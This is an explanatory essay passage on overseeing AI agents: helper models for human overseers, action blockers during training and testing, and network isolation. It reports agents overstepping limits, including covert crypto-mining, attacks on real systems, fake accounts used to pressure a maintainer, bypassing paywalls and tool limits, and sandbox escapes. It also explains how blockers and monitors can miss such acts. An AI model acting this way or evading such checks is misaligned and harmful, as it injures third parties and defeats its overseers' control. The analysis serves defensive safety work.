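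The same arrangement could help an overseer who blocks actions. In the example of the email that offers exclusive rights to a second customer, a helper could search the company's contracts and show the overseer the conflicting clause. The overseer could check the clause in a minute, though finding it might have taken days. The proposal depends on checking being easier than finding. Each helper's job has to be narrower than the main agent's and easier for a person to evaluate, so that the chain ends with tasks people can judge unaided.

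The main objection is that the helpers' errors may accumulate. Suppose the first helper misses 5% of the dangerous emails, people rely on it to train a second, and the second inherits those misses and misses another 5% of the rest. After five levels, the helper misses about 23%. If people instead corrected half of the inherited misses at every level, the total would settle at around 10%. How far errors accumulate therefore depends on how many people can find for themselves. They are worst at finding errors on the tasks for which they need help, and a helper that overlooks a contract can't point them to the relevant clause.

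Helpers built from similar language models may make the same mistakes, in which case adding more of them will not help much. StepSafe's blocker, for example, could learn any consistent mistake made by the language model that labeled its training data.

Overman and Bayati's *The Oversight Game* (2025) is instead about when the human should look at all. At each step, the agent chooses whether to act alone or ask, and the human simultaneously chooses whether to trust it or oversee it. If the agent asks while the human is overseeing, the human can correct the action or shut the agent down. Both learn from the results. Under certain conditions on their rewards, any move toward independence that benefits the agent can't make the human worse off. In a small grid world, the agent learned to ask when an action was risky, and the human learned to oversee then. The guarantee concerns incentives, so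 it does not help if the agent fails to notice a danger. Learning from results is also unsuitable when even one bad result is unacceptable.

### Blocking while a language model is still training

Auto mode protects people who use a finished model, while HIRL was designed for an agent still in training. A harmful action that gets past the blocker does more damage during training because the agent can learn from it. If a coding agent gets a forbidden command past auto mode, that session does not change the model. In training, the same command could earn a reward, making the agent more likely to repeat it, as happened with the deaths in Road Runner.

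In at least one well-documented case, a language model took harmful actions during reinforcement learning. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report on an agent called ROME, reports that Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the team's training servers. The team first suspected a configuration error or an intruder. When they compared the firewall's records with their training logs, the suspicious traffic consistently matched episodes in which the agent was running code. The agent had used the servers' processors to mine cryptocurrency and had opened a hidden connection to an outside computer, though neither was requested or needed for its tasks.

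A language-model blocker would probably have stopped the outside connection, since the command that opens one is well known and auto mode's rules cover similar acts. Cryptocurrency mining is harder to catch if the agent hides it inside a longer program, because the blocker would have to read the program to see what it does. The agent's software could already check commands before they ran and intercept destructive ones, but mining isn't destructive. The firewall raised an alert only after the traffic had begun. The team responded by training the model on examples of safe behavior in risky tasks, which may make such actions rarer but doesn't stop any particular one.

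By August 2026, Anthropic was blocking actions during training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that watches models during tests for attempts to escape the test environment. It blocks these actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a human. Anthropic then added a similar classifier to its riskier training environments, modified so that training would not reward models for evading it. Without those modifications, the classifier could have the same drawback as HIRL's penalty for blocked actions.

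The environments an agent trains in can affect how hard it later tries to get past a blocker. Anthropic deliberately trained one model on 80 environments in which models could earn reward by cheating. In simulated tests, that model repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring so that it could cheat on a task. It had not misbehaved as much before this training. Human reviewers also made mistakes, sometimes dismissing correct warnings about flawed environments as false alarms.

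### Harm done during tests

Developers also test models by giving them tasks that would be dangerous in the real world, such as breaking into a simulated network. In several cases in 2026, the models affected real systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), its model Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs of a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. The model's actions included submitting malicious code to a real software project and creating fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer.

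A blocker that had been told which systems were part of the test would probably have caught this. When the institute replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. But when asked separately whether attacking would be harmful, it often answered that it would. A language-model blocker is always asked separately and has no task to finish, so it may recognize a harm that the agent ignores.

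Four other incidents would have been harder for a blocker to catch. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes tests in which Claude was told it was in a simulation with no internet access, although a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. It then gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. A blocker with the same false information might have approved the attacks as part of the exercise. A simple check for connections to public addresses would not have depended on what anyone believed about the test.

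Anthropic later scanned 481 million transcripts, including some from reinforcement learning, and found no other incident as severe. That suggests such incidents are rare, but an earlier scan had missed one of the four.

The actions in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) were less serious, and Anthropic reports minimal harm. In most of the categories Anthropic lists, Claude met an obstacle and worked around it instead of stopping. For example, it accessed data that a website had placed behind a fee or an access token, and it used link-shortening services to avoid the limits on its web-reading tool. It also submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.

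A rule against bypassing restrictions would probably cover the fee, since attempts to get around a paywall are usually easy to recognize. A shortened link, however, looks harmless unless the blocker has the information that the tool just refused the original address. Auto mode's blocker does not receive the results of the agent's actions, so it could easily miss this kind of bypass. To block the form, it would need information showing that the website was real and that nobody had authorized the submission.

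OpenAI also had a serious incident in July 2026, when its models used an unknown flaw to escape a sealed environment during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the guardrails on its released products would have detected the incident as unsafe. Showing this for a known incident is easier than catching the next one, but the finding suggests that the immediate problem was often that a working safeguard was not switched on. Developers turn safeguards off in these tests because a blocker that stops all hacking would prevent them from measuring how well a model can hack. They therefore need a blocker that allows attacks on the listed targets and stops all others.

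### Cutting off the internet instead

Isolation prevents many of these harms without anyone having to recognize them. An agent with no outside connection can't attack a stranger's website, however innocent its commands look. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. The UK institute also stopped giving models internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests.

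But isolation can also fail. Anthropic's four incidents happened because someone had misconfigured the environment, and OpenAI's models got out of an environment that was supposed to be sealed. Anthropic now asks outside testers to check the isolation before every evaluation and to have the model try to escape under close supervision. It also advises them to tell the model that it should not use the internet, rather than that it has no access. If the claim about access turns out to be false, the model may conclude that the real systems it finds are simulated.

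Isolation and blocking usually fail for different reasons, so it makes sense to use both. A sealed network stays sealed even if the blocker misreads a command. A mistake in configuring the isolation doesn't make the blocker worse at recognizing an attack, unless the blocker relies on the same false description of the environment.

An agent can solve programming exercises in isolation with little disadvantage, but it can't learn to use live websites or deal with real customers offline. Developers can train an email assistant on simulated mail with no outside connection, but this works only to the extent that the simulated customers are realistic. Once the assistant sends real mail, developers have to let some messages out and need a way to decide which ones.
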